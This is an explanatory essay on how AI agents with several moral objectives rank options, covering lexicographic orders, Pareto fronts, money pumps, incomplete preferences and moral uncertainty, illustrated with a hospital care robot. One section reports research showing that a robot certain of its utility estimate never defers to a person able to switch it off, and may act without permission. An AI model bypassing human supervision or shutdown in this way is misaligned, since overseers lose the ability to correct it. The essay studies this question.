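The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued function represents a lexicographic ranking when scores can vary continuously. To see why, suppose one did, with autonomy and compliance each taking any value from 0 to 10. At each level of autonomy, full compliance must score higher than zero compliance, which leaves a gap between the two scores. The gap for a higher level of autonomy must lie entirely above the gap for a lower one, because the option with more autonomy ranks higher even with zero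 compliance. The gaps therefore never overlap, so each contains a fraction that no other gap contains. But there are more levels of autonomy between 0 and 10 than there are fractions, so the function can't exist.

This refutes the general claim that anyone who can rank all the options must have a utility function. It doesn't refute the claim that some function fits any single choice, since a robot that leaves still maximizes the function that gives Leave a score of 1. It also doesn't avoid moral tradeoffs, because the ranking is complete and no amount of compliance makes up for even the smallest loss of autonomy. Few people who favour Pareto fronts out of respect for several values would accept such a ranking.

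If there are finitely many policies to choose from, ordinary weights can reproduce the lexicographic choice. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar prove this in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* for an agent with its own goal and an ethical objective, which includes penalties for breaking norms and rewards for praiseworthy acts. The agent should first be as ethical as possible, then do as well as it can on its own goal.

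Let V be a policy's return on the agent's own goal and E its ethical return, and let V* and E* be the returns of the policy the designers want. With a weight of w on ethics, that policy beats a less ethical one if

V* + wE* > V + wE, or w > (V − V*)/(E* − E)

The denominator is positive because the other policy is less ethical, so the threshold weight is finite. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, so with a weight above the largest threshold, the ethical policy scores higher than all the unethical ones.

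To find the smallest such weight, the algorithm first computes the policies that are best under some positive ethical weight. It then needs to compare only the two most ethical of these, because the best policy becomes more ethical as the weight rises, and the last change is from the second most ethical to the most ethical.

This was tested in a small game in which garbage blocks an agent's path. The agent loses one point per step and gains 20 for reaching its destination. It also receives an ethical reward of 10 points for putting the garbage in a bin and minus 10 for throwing it at another agent. Three policies can be optimal.

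| Policy | Return on own goal | Ethical return | Ethical weight at which it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage without regard for the other agent | 4.67 | −5 | Below 0.52 |
| Moves the garbage aside without hitting anyone | 1.43 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.7 |
| Takes the garbage to a bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

The last threshold is (1.43 − 0.59)/(2.4 − 1.2) = 0.7. With a weight of 0.71, an ordinary single-reward learning algorithm learned to use the bin, and its returns settled within 1,500 episodes. A later version, *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022), makes the ethical rewards a tenth as large, which raises the required weight from 0.7 to 7, so the weight has no moral meaning apart from the units of the rewards.

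The same calculation works for the care robot. If compliance has a weight of 1, Leave beats Insist when the weight on autonomy is above 1, Warn when it is above 8/7, and Persuade when it is above 7/3. Any autonomy weight above 7/3 therefore produces the lexicographic choice, which means a compliance weight below 0.3 if the two weights add up to 1. An observer who sees the robot leave can't tell whether autonomy has absolute priority over compliance or just two and a half times its weight.

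Adding an option can reveal the difference. Suppose the robot could gain 5 points of compliance by giving up only 0.1 points of autonomy, at (5, 9.9). The autonomy weight would then have to exceed 50 for Leave to stay ranked first. At (5, 9.99), it would have to exceed 500. As the loss of autonomy shrinks toward zero, the required weight grows without limit. This is how Debreu's result reappears in a finite problem.

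Weights that select the right policy can also rank the other policies wrongly. An even mix of Insist and Leave averages (5, 5). Insisting on 30% of visits and persuading on the rest averages (7.9, 4.9). The lexicographic rule prefers the even mix because it has more autonomy, but with an autonomy weight of 3, the even mix scores 20 and the other scores 22.6. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, calls a utility function quasi-representative if it has the same best policies as the original preferences. Such a function is enough for an agent that always finds the best policy, but learning agents often fail to find it.

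The construction also assumes that some policy breaks no norms and is as praiseworthy as possible, which leaves out the cases that trouble pluralists most. The later version explicitly excludes moral dilemmas. If compliance and autonomy both count as ethical objectives, none of the care robot's available policies is best on both, so someone has to decide which objective comes first before the algorithm can start.

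Strict priority is also awkward in practice, because exact ties almost never occur when an agent estimates returns from experience, so the second objective almost never matters. A designer could treat differences in autonomy of up to one point as ties, but this can make the agent's preferences circular. Suppose a robot's options have compliance and autonomy scores of (0, 10), (1, 9) and (2, 8). It prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, because autonomy counts as tied in each pair and the preferred option has more compliance. But it prefers the first to the third, because the first has two more points of autonomy.

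### What a single reward cannot express

The dispute over whether one reward is enough for intelligence concerns a narrower kind of function. According to Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, Sutton said in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". In their longer reply to Sutton's group, Vamplew and colleagues accept that a reward can represent a linear weighting, but argue that no scalar can represent a lexicographic ordering. They also deny that a single reward is the general case, since it is a vector with one entry.

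Whether choosing one policy implies a utility function depends on what a reward has to do. A reward can make almost any deterministic policy best if the designer already knows which policy that is. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets a stricter standard, requiring a reward to rank all policies in the same order as the preferences it represents. The paper reports that this is possible only if the preferences satisfy five conditions, one of which is that every pair of options is comparable.

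Skalse and Abate use the stricter standard because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. They study Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's current situation and action. They prove that such a reward can reproduce a ranking based on several objectives only if the ranking comes from a linear weighting of those objectives. This is because a policy's total for the single reward and its total for each objective are all weighted sums of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. If the single total depends only on the objectives' totals, it has to be a weighted sum of them.

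A single Markov reward cannot rank policies by maximin. In the care robot example, Insist and Leave both score zero under maximin, but an even mix of them averages (5, 5) and scores 5. A Markov reward would give the mix the average of the totals for Insist and Leave, so it can't rank the mix above both. Skalse and Abate show that such a reward can't represent lexicographic or threshold rankings either, apart from degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

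This limits Markov rewards, but not utility functions in general. Maximin's utility function is the lower of the two average scores. The threshold rule's is the earlier function that counts compliance only when autonomy is at least 3. Skalse and Abate suggest that agents could learn to directly maximize any smooth function of their average returns, including a softened version of maximin.

Defenders of a single reward can also give the agent more information. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley consider a rule that maximizes one objective once another has reached a threshold. An agent might meet the threshold halfway through an episode and fall below it later, so it can be rewarded only at the end. It also needs to know its running totals to choose well. With these totals and a reward at the end, a single reward can express the rule for each episode, but the agent learns slowly without earlier rewards.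 It also can't use this reward to apply the rule to its averages over many episodes, so it can follow ESR but not SER.

Some moral aims cause a different problem, because they concern what could happen as well as what does. Skalse and Abate give the example of requiring an agent always to be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does. Autonomy can work the same way, since a patient who accepts the medicine may still care about having been free to refuse it. A designer who knows exactly how an environment works can write a reward that captures such an aim there. But Skalse and Abate prove that, except in trivial cases, no single reward captures it in every environment, so a reward that protects the freedom to refuse in one hospital could fail in another where refusing works differently.

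Designers who give up Markov rewards don't necessarily avoid a complete ranking of policies. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of specifying an agent's objective, all of which rank all the available policies. None can express everything the others can while also being easy to optimize. The researchers suspect that the most expressive ones are impractical in general.

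Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley acknowledge that their multi-objective approach "also involves a scalarisation step". The agent receives a separate reward for each objective and applies the utility function internally. The function guides the agent's choice, and no observer has to infer one from its behaviour.

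## Whether repeated choices require consistent weights

A hospital robot makes the same kind of choice many times, and choices that are each undominated can add up to a dominated total. Suppose the robot insists with one patient and leaves another alone. Both policies are on the Pareto front, but the two visits together produce 10 points of compliance and 10 of autonomy, while persuading both patients would have produced 14 of each. The table shows every pair of policies from the front.

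| Two visits | Total | A pair that dominates it |
|---|---|---|
| Insist, Insist | (20, 0) | None |
| Insist, Warn | (18, 3) | None |
| Insist, Persuade | (17, 7) | None |
| Warn, Warn | (16, 6) | Insist, Persuade |
| Warn, Persuade | (15, 10) | None |
| Persuade, Persuade | (14, 14) | None |
| Insist, Leave | (10, 10) | Persuade, Persuade |
| Warn, Leave | (8, 13) | Persuade, Persuade |
| Persuade, Leave | (7, 17) | None |
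| Leave, Leave | (0, 20) | None |

This gives critics of Pareto-based agents a better argument than the one about single choices. They can point to something the robot could have done that scores higher on both of its own objectives, so they no longer need a function that fits whatever it did.

### Why efficient totals need common weights

A robot can avoid this waste by using the same positive weights for every patient. Let w be the weights and V₁ to Vₙ the return vectors of the policies it follows with n patients. Then

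w·(V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ) = w·V₁ + w·V₂ + … + w·Vₙ

If the robot picks the policy with the highest weighted score for each patient, it also gets the highest possible weighted score for the total. If the weights are all positive, no other possible total dominates this one, just as with a single choice.

The reverse also holds if the front of possible totals has no dents. Any undominated total is then best under some set of non-negative weights. If another policy for one of the robot's patients scored higher under those weights, switching to it would raise the weighted score of the total, which is already as high as possible. Each of the robot's choices must therefore be best under the same weights.

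Common weights require the same exchange rate between compliance and autonomy for every patient, but not the same policy. If a patient needs insulin, Insist might be worth 40 points of compliance instead of 10. With equal weights, the agent would then choose Insist for this patient, with a score of 20, and Persuade for patients with the usual menu.

When options are indivisible, an undominated total can include an option that no linear weights select, such as Warn. Warning one patient and persuading another gives (15, 10), which is undominated. But the robot can warn at most one patient before its total becomes dominated. Among a thousand patients with the same options, it could replace any two warnings with one Insist and one Persuade and gain a point on each objective.

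The Shapley–Folkman theorem generalizes this. If a robot could reach a total on average by mixing policies at every visit, it can reach the same total by mixing at no more visits than it has objectives and following a single policy at each of the others. The dents therefore stop growing as the number of patients rises. At a compliance weight of 0.7, a single warning lowers the weighted score by half a point, which is 0.0005 points per patient on a ward of a thousand. If totals are what matter, a robot that serves many patients without waste has to behave almost exactly as if it had fixed linear weights.

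### Budgets for saving lives

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety, gives a hospital version of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). An administrator has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. His options include a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three lives, a $1 million liver transplant for a five-year-old, and $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses that should save a hundred lives.

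If Robert saves as many lives as possible, an observer can find a price per life that fits his decisions. If that price is $500,000, for example, he takes the options that cost less than this per life and rejects those that cost more. If no price fits, he could save more people by spending the same money differently. Suppose he spends a million dollars on the transplant, which saves one person, and turns down ten dialysis machines that would each save three. The same money would have bought all ten machines and saved thirty people.

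Robert doesn't need to have a price per life in mind. He may find the idea offensive and just rearrange the budget until he can't find a way to save any more lives. If he takes every option below $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, with none in between, any price in that range fits his choices. Yudkowsky also allows for options that can't be partly funded. A programme that saves a hundred thousand lives for $200 million costs only $2,000 per life, but Robert can't afford it. He might also spend his last $4 million on saving 8 lives because he doesn't have the $5 million that would save 15.

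The argument extends to people with several aims. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She swaps the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then swaps one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is 3 fewer apples than she started with and no more oranges. The first swap makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples, the second only if it is worth at most 2, and the third only if it is worth at most 3.

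Actual spending on safety looks far from consistent. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected estimates for 587 measures in the United States. The median cost per year of life saved was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for toxin control. Individual measures ranged from saving more money than they cost to costing over $10 billion per year of life saved.

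Tammy Tengs later calculated how many years of life a consistent price could save, in a report for the National Center for Policy Analysis, an American think tank. For 185 measures with national data, the country was spending about $21.4 billion a year and saving about 592,000 years of life. The same money could have saved about 1,230,000 years if it had funded every measure that cost less than about $600,000 per year of life and none that cost more. For example, screening black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life, while controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million. Moving $45,000 from emission control to screening would have gained 192 years of life and, at those rates, lost about three days.

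In a 1996 study of the same 185 measures, Tengs and John Graham estimated that reallocation could save 60,200 more lives a year, or save as many lives as before for $31.1 billion less. That saving is larger than the total cost of the measures, which is possible only if some neglected measures would save more money than they cost.

The law professor Lisa Heinzerling disputes these figures. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), she reports that the Environmental Protection Agency had put into effect only eleven of the 90 environmental measures among the 185. According to Tengs, the study assumed zero implementation for only 20 of the 185 measures. It must therefore have assumed spending on at least 59 rules that were never in force. Since no one was spending that money, it could not be redirected to other measures. Heinzerling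 also objects that the research ignored benefits other than lives saved and relied on controversial judgments about whose lives are worth saving.

The doubts about implementation make the figure of 60,200 lives unreliable, but they don't affect the argument for a common price. The missing benefits are more relevant to that argument, because an observer who leaves out an objective can see inconsistency where there is none. If a rule on toxins also protects a river, for example, its high cost per year of life may be consistent with fixed weights on a longer list of objectives. But adding an objective to excuse each anomaly can make any spending look consistent.

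### Whether one patient's autonomy adds to another's

Robert is aiming for a total, and a dollar buys the same things wherever he takes it from. The care-robot argument depends on the more doubtful assumption that one patient's autonomy can be added to another's.

Suppose the robot insists with Ana and leaves Ben alone. Ana gets (10, 0) and Ben gets (0, 10). Persuading both would have given each (7, 7), costing Ana three points of compliance and Ben three points of autonomy. So if each patient's compliance and autonomy count as separate objectives, four in all, persuading both does not dominate the robot's choice. All sixteen ways of assigning the four policies on the front to Ana and Ben are undominated, because any change that helps a patient on one objective hurts the same patient on the other.

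Adding the patients' scores already scalarizes them, with a weight of one on each patient. The argument from totals therefore applies to an agent that accepts gains in one patient's autonomy as compensation for losses in another's, and such an agent should also trade autonomy for compliance at a fixed rate. But the argument doesn't justify fixed weights to someone who rejects compensation between patients. People might reject it if they share John Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons.

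Addition is easier to accept in some cases than in others. Most people would agree that Robert should save three lives instead of one if he can't save all four. If the robot visits Ana every day for a year, the autonomy she loses on Monday and gains on Tuesday at least belongs to the same person. Ana and Ben might also agree to add their scores before they know who will get which treatment. If a coin toss decides which of them gets Insist and which gets Leave, each can expect an average of (5, 5), and both would be better off with Persuade at (7, 7). This is a good reason not to combine Insist with Leave. It is a weaker reason to replace two warnings with one Insist and one Persuade, because one patient would then have no autonomy.

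Fairness requires a robot to treat patients in the same circumstances the same way, whether or not their scores are added together. This calls for a consistent policy, but not for consistent linear weights. A robot that warns every patient treats them all alike, although no linear weights explain its choices. Consistent weights also don't guarantee fairness, since a robot that insists with half of its patients and persuades the rest fits a compliance weight of 0.7 while treating like cases differently.

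### Rankings with gaps

An agent that won't trade autonomy for compliance at any fixed rate may have an incomplete ranking, in which for some pairs of options, neither option is better and the two are not equally good. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson calls this a preferential gap in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). One of his examples, from Jean-Paul Sartre, is the choice between caring for one's mother and fighting for one's country.

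The usual test for a gap is to improve one option slightly and see whether it becomes better than the other. An extra tenth of a point of compliance, for example, need not make Insist better than Leave. Similarly, someone torn between mother and country will probably still be torn if the army pension gets slightly better. Joseph Raz treated this insensitivity to small improvements as the mark of incommensurable values. Ruth Chang used a similar argument to propose that options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

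The test isn't conclusive, because a person might not know which option is better, and a small pension wouldn't remove that doubt. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact conditions under which such arguments reveal an incomplete ranking. They also conclude that the arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice. Ignorance could explain the gaps in the robot's ranking only if there is a correct exchange rate that its designers have failed to find. If they deliberately gave it no ranking beyond dominance, the gaps are part of its design.

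No single utility function can represent a ranking with gaps of this kind. Suppose a clumsier way of insisting scores (9, 0), so the robot prefers Insist to Clumsy Insist but ranks neither against Leave. Treating the gaps as ties would make both ways of insisting equal to Leave, and therefore to each other, which contradicts the robot's preference for Insist. *Why Not Subagents?* states the general rule that this contradiction arises whenever one option is better than another and a third is not ranked against either.

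A set of utility functions can represent an incomplete ranking. The economist Robert Aumann studied such rankings in 1962, using the example of someone choosing between cocoa and a lottery for coffee or tea. The person prefers the lottery when coffee is unlikely and cocoa when coffee is likely, but may have no preference for a range of probabilities in between. Aumann showed that, under suitable conditions, a single utility function can match all the preferences a person has, but it also ranks the pairs that the person leaves unranked.

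Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a fuller result in 2004. If the ranking is transitive and continuous, and mixing two options with the same third option never changes their order, there is a set U of utility functions such that

A is at least as good as B exactly when E[u(A)] ≥ E[u(B)] for every u in U

A Pareto-based agent has this form, with one function for each objective. It does not rank Insist against Leave because the two functions rank them in opposite orders. Adding every weighted sum of compliance and autonomy to the set would not change the agent's rankings, since whenever both objectives rank one option higher, every weighted sum does too.

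Designers can also accept a range of weights, which is a middle course between requiring full dominance and fixing a single exchange rate. Suppose a committee agrees only that the weight on compliance should be between 0.4 and 0.6. Persuade ranks first because it scores 7 throughout that range and no other policy scores more than 6, so the committee can choose it without agreeing on an exact weight. Insist and Leave remain unranked against each other, since Insist scores higher at 0.6 and Leave scores higher at 0.4.

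Several philosophers and AI researchers consider such rankings reasonable. Bradley argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) that rationality does not require complete preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues suggest vector-valued utilities as one way to represent people with incommensurable values.

### The exploitation argument

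Critics reply that an agent with gaps in its ranking can lose things it values through a series of choices that all seem permissible. Suppose the robot is about to follow Insist, at (10, 0), when someone offers to switch it to Leave, at (0, 10). Neither is better, so it may accept. It then gets an offer to switch to Clumsy Insist, at (9, 0). Neither Leave nor Clumsy Insist is better, so it may accept again. It has now swapped Insist for something worse. Philosophers call a sequence like this a money pump, because the lost point could be a payment to whoever makes the offers.

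A robot with fixed linear weights would never make both swaps, because moving from Insist to Leave makes sense only if the weight on compliance is at most 0.5, and moving from Leave to Clumsy Insist makes sense only if that weight is at least 10/19, or about 0.53.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales examines a version of this argument, which holds that advanced AI systems will avoid exploitation and that to do so they must act as if they maximize expected utility. Bales concludes that the argument fails and recommends using several kinds of model for such systems. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem shows that agents must act as if they maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Money-pump arguments need extra premises about how an agent chooses over time, and an agent with incomplete preferences can reject some of these premises.

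Thornley's remedy is for the agent to refuse any option worse than one it turned down earlier. After turning down Insist at (10, 0), the robot declines Clumsy Insist at (9, 0) and stays with Leave. This never makes it act against its preferences, because Leave was already a permissible choice.

Sami Petersen develops the idea formally in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. From the plans acceptable at the time of choosing, the agent picks one that was not worse than another such plan available earlier. Petersen proves that if the agent knows which choices lie ahead, it never ends up with a plan worse than another available plan. The result also holds under uncertainty if the agent works backwards from its last choice. Working backwards is not enough by itself, because an agent that does so under Bradley's rule for incomplete preferences can still miss a sure gain.

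Gustafsson defends the exploitation argument with decision-tree separability, the premise that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent still has. Once Insist is no longer available, it should not affect the choice between Leave and Clumsy Insist. A robot that had started with Leave would be free to switch to Clumsy Insist, and a robot that has turned down Insist has the same options, so it should be free to switch too.

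*Money-Pump Arguments* assumes that an agent's rationality shouldn't depend on the situations it happens to face, so one possible case of exploitation is enough to condemn a set of preferences, even if hospital robots are rarely offered such swaps. Gustafsson also adds a principle of caution to construct a case in which the agent has to accept a loss. Under this principle, an agent should avoid reaching a later choice that might leave it worse off and can't leave it better off, even if avoiding it means a small loss. But a robot that controls its later choices would lose less by reaching the choice and declining the worse option.

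Separability is harder to dismiss, but it concerns which choices are permissible. Even if the robot is permitted to take Clumsy Insist, it can have a settled habit of declining it. Gustafsson can reply that a rational agent's preferences should forbid the loss, instead of relying on a habit to prevent it. That may count against calling the robot perfectly rational, but it doesn't show that anyone can exploit the robot.

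### Whether memory amounts to fixed weights

A robot with such a habit avoids waste, but it may do so by acting as if it had weights all along. Suppose it applies the memory rule to its objectives totaled over two patients. If it insists with the first patient, it can insist with, warn or persuade the second, but it can't leave the second alone, because persuading both would have been better. If it leaves the first patient alone, it can only persuade the second or leave them alone too. The earlier choice creates these restrictions, since all four policies are undominated for the second patient considered separately.

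With a thousand patients, the restrictions are severe. The robot can combine Insist with Persuade and perhaps a single Warn, which fits a compliance weight of 0.7, or Persuade with Leave, which fits a weight of 0.3. It can't combine Insist with Leave. Over the year, it will therefore appear to act almost exactly like a robot with fixed weights. But its weights emerge from its choices rather than guiding them, so two robots with the same program could end up with different weights.

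Petersen denies that this completes the agent's preferences, and compares the agent to a hungry, thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule still had no preference when it set out. A commenter on the essay objects that the agent picks its complete preferences at the start and then acts on them. The commenter adds that for many safety purposes, actual behaviour matters more than which plans were once permissible.

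A patient who arrives in December faces a robot whose earlier choices have in effect fixed an exchange rate between moral objectives, even though the committee can truthfully report in January that it has not chosen one. But the committee has let whatever happened to the first few patients determine that rate, which is hard to defend if those patients were no more important than the rest.

Memory has this effect only if the total outcome across patients matters. If each patient's outcome counts separately, leaving Ben alone is not worse than any option the robot turned down for him, whatever it did with Ana. The rule then does little more than stop the robot from accepting a worse version of a treatment it has already declined for the same patient.

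Petersen also considers options that the agent did not foresee. The choice stays open between available options that aren't ranked against each other, provided that no other option is better than any of them. For a single patient, these options are Insist, Warn, Persuade and Leave. A further theorem limits how many gaps the rule can close, but it assumes that if A is comparable with B and B with C, then A is comparable with C. Pareto dominance doesn't satisfy this condition, because Warn and Persuade both dominate Lecture but aren't comparable with each other. The limit therefore doesn't automatically apply to a Pareto-based agent.

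Robots can share weights more easily than records of their past choices. Suppose two robots work on separate wards, and one insists while the other leaves its patient alone. Neither has broken the memory rule according to its own records, but the hospital ends up with (10, 10) instead of (14, 14). The robots could prevent this by exchanging records before every visit, or the hospital could give both of them the same weights once. A large organization that cares about totals therefore has a practical reason to set weights, even if its values have no natural exchange rate.

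### Sealed envelopes

Gaps cause a different problem when the agent doesn't know what it is choosing. The philosopher Caspar Hare described this puzzle, now called opaque sweetening, in 2010. In a version for the care robot, a coin toss decides which of two envelopes contains instructions to insist and which contains instructions to leave. The right-hand envelope also contains a small improvement, worth 0.1 points on each objective. The robot has to choose an envelope without looking inside, then follow its instructions.

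| Coin | Left-hand envelope | Right-hand envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | (10, 0) | (0.1, 10.1) |
| Tails | (0, 10) | (10.1, 0.1) |
| Average | (5, 5) | (5.1, 5.1) |

The right-hand envelope seems clearly better, because it offers the same chances of insisting and leaving plus a bonus. But whichever way the coin landed, the contents of the two envelopes cannot be ranked against each other, so the robot would have no preference if it could look inside both. It is puzzling that the robot should prefer one envelope when it knows less.

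In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson argue that the agent must prefer the right-hand envelope. They defend the principle that one gamble is better than another if it gives the same chances of better final outcomes. They reject the rival view that an agent may choose any gamble guaranteed not to lead to a worse result, along with the arguments for it from full information and from the priority of final outcomes.

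A robot that compares return vectors follows their advice, since (5.1, 5.1) dominates (5, 5). Any agent that ranks gambles by a set of expected utilities also follows it, if each utility rises with the improvement. A robot that compares results only case by case could take either envelope. If it always took the left-hand one, it would give up an average of 100 points on each objective over a thousand such choices. An agent may therefore be unable to rank some outcomes and still need firm preferences between gambles over those outcomes.

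### Learners that assume a complete ranking

A person with an incomplete ranking may also give different answers when repeatedly forced to choose. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study how a robot trying to learn the person's preferences would see these answers. They point out that developers usually align language models with data from people who must pick one of two answers and can't call them incomparable.

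In their model, the person has two utilities and settles each forced choice by weighting them. The weight varies randomly from one choice to the next around an average t, with less variation when a strength parameter s is large. Let a be the first option's advantage on one utility and b its advantage on the other, either of which may be negative. The probability that the person picks the first option is approximately

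Φ((ta + (1 − t)b) / (τ|a − b|)), where τ = √(t(1 − t)/s)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the score into a probability. Suppose a nurse's average weight on compliance is 0.55 and s is 100. The nurse picks Insist over Leave about 84% of the time, but picks Persuade over Lecture practically every time, because Persuade is better on both objectives. The nurse's choices vary most when the objectives conflict and the average weight nearly balances them.

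A learner that assumes one complete ranking can explain these reversals only as mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this explanation affects whether a robot accepts supervision. In their game, the robot can carry out its own proposal, do nothing, or defer to a person, who can accept the proposal or switch the robot off. Deferring is never the robot's best move if it treats its estimate of the person's utility as certain and believes that the person makes mistakes.

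The result changes if the person may call options incomparable and the robot learns a utility for each objective. Deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, whether or not the robot is uncertain. This doesn't guarantee supervision, because if the proposal and the status quo are incomparable, acting without permission may also be undominated, and the robot may then choose either. The original problem also depends on the robot's certainty, since a robot that recognizes its uncertainty may defer even when it assumes a complete ranking.

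The nurse's reversals need not be wasteful either. If Insist and Leave are the only options, every combination of them over many patients gives an undominated total, and all of these combinations are consistent with weighting compliance and autonomy equally. A learner that records the minority of Leave answers as errors is therefore wrong even if choices are judged only by whether their totals are efficient. If Persuade were also available, insisting with some patients and leaving others would produce less of both compliance and autonomy than persuading more of them, and there would be better evidence that the nurse had made a mistake.

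## Agreement among moral theories as a minimum requirement

Each number on the care-robot menu measures one value, either compliance or autonomy. A designer who doesn't know which moral theory is correct could replace the values with theories, giving each option one score per theory. An act's utilitarian score would measure how much it adds to everyone's well-being. Its deontological score would depend mainly on whether it breaks a moral rule, such as a rule against lying. The theories will often disagree, but the designer can at least require the robot to respect whatever they agree on.

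Let tᵢ(a) be the score that theory i gives to option a. The requirement has a weak and a strong version:

Weak unanimity condition: if tᵢ(a) > tᵢ(b) for every theory i, then a ranks above b overall.

Under the strong unanimity condition, a ranks above b overall if tᵢ(a) ≥ tᵢ(b) for every theory i and tᵢ(a) > tᵢ(b) for at least one.

Economists call these the weak and strong Pareto principles. The strong condition is Pareto dominance with theories in place of objectives.

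Suppose the designer considers two theories. A health-centred theory gives compliance a weight of 0.8 and autonomy 0.2, and a balanced theory gives each 0.5.

| Policy | Health-centred theory | Balanced theory |
|---|---|---|
| Insist | 8 | 5 |
| Warn | 7 | 5.5 |
| Persuade | 7 | 7 |
| Leave | 2 | 5 |
| Lecture | 5.2 | 4 |

Both conditions rank Warn and Persuade above Leave, although none of these policies dominates another on compliance and autonomy. The theories can agree on rankings that dominance leaves open because each theory already contains an exchange rate between the two values. Only the strong condition ranks Persuade above Warn, because the two policies tie under the health-centred theory. Neither condition ranks Insist against Persuade. Relying on agreement among theories therefore avoids trading one theory off against another, but it still depends on how each theory trades compliance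 off against autonomy.

The exact wording of the strong condition matters if the theories leave some options unranked. Hedden points out in *Parity and Pareto* that many well-known writers state the condition with "not worse" where it should say "at least as good", and that this version makes rankings circular. Suppose one theory ranks a above b, another ranks b above c, a third ranks c above a, and none ranks any other pair. Each option is then better than the next on one theory and not worse on the others, so a beats b, b beats c and c beats a.

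The unanimity condition is attractive because the designer doesn't have to decide how likely each theory is to be correct or how one theory's scores compare with another's. Comparing scores can be very hard. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, consider killing one person to save fifty, which utilitarianism requires and a theory of rights forbids. They find it intuitively unclear which theory has more at stake. They also suggest that Kant's ethics only ranks acts, with murder worse than lying and lying worse than failing to help someone, and contains no fact about how much worse. Unanimity needs only each theory's ranking, so its verdicts don't change if one theory's scores are multiplied by a thousand or if a theory is split into two versions that rank the options alike.

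### How little agreement decides

If n theories rank a pair of options independently and at random, the probability that they all agree is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. Two theories agree half the time, five agree about 6% of the time, and ten agree about 0.2% of the time.

Real moral theories are not independent, since killing for fun is wrong under nearly all of them. If each of ten theories has a 90% chance of matching common sense on a given pair, they are unanimous about 35% of the time. But designers seldom need help with the cases on which everyone agrees, and the theories are less likely to be unanimous on harder moral questions.

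Adding a theory to the list can remove unanimous verdicts, but it can create one only under the strong condition, and only between options that every earlier theory ranks as equal. A theory with a credence of 0.1% can block a verdict as effectively as one with a credence of 60%, and a list that contains both a theory and its exact reverse yields no verdicts. The designer could exclude theories with very low credences, but would then have to assign credences and choose a cut-off, which the condition was supposed to make unnecessary.

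A robot also has to do something when the theories disagree. One cautious rule is to depart from a default only if the change is an improvement under every theory. Under the strong condition and the two theories above, a robot whose default is Leave may switch to Insist, Warn or Persuade. If it switches to Insist, it has to stay there, because Insist ranks first on the health-centred theory. A robot whose default is Persuade has to keep persuading. With the same theories and options, the default therefore determines whether the patient has 0 or 7 points of autonomy. If the designer adds a theory based only on autonomy, a robot whose default is Leave can never switch.

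### Vetoes and Arrow's theorem

A rule that respects unanimity and also settles more disagreements is hard to design. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed this for voters in 1951, and the same mathematics applies to moral theories. Arrow required a rule to work for every combination of rankings and to satisfy both the weak unanimity condition and independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the overall ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two. With at least three options and a finite number of voters, any rule that meets these conditions and always produces a complete and transitive ranking must make one voter a dictator, whose strict preferences the overall ranking always follows.

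Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, keeps Arrow's other conditions but lets the overall ranking leave some pairs of options unranked. The overall ranking must then place a above b whenever every member of one particular group, called an oligarchy, does. If even one member ranks a above b, the overall ranking can't place b above a or level with it. The overall ranking therefore leaves a pair unranked when two members rank it in opposite orders.

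The proof starts with the smallest group of theories whose agreement always settles the overall ranking. Suppose some members of this group rank x above y, but the overall ranking places y at least as high as x. Now add an option w. The members that rank x above y place w between the two, the remaining members place w below both, and every theory outside the group ranks w above y. All the members rank x above w, so x is above w overall. Since y is at least as high as x, y is also above w overall, even though only the remaining members rank y above w. A standard lemma shows that if a group prevails once against all other theories, its agreement always settles the ranking. The remaining members would then be a smaller group whose agreement always settles the ranking, which contradicts the assumption that the original group was the smallest.

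A theory's influence therefore cannot be proportional to its credence. With three theories, only seven groups could form the oligarchy. If the designer gives vetoes to theories with credences of 0.6 and 0.3, a third theory with a credence of 0.1 can affect the result only when one of the other two ranks a pair as equal.

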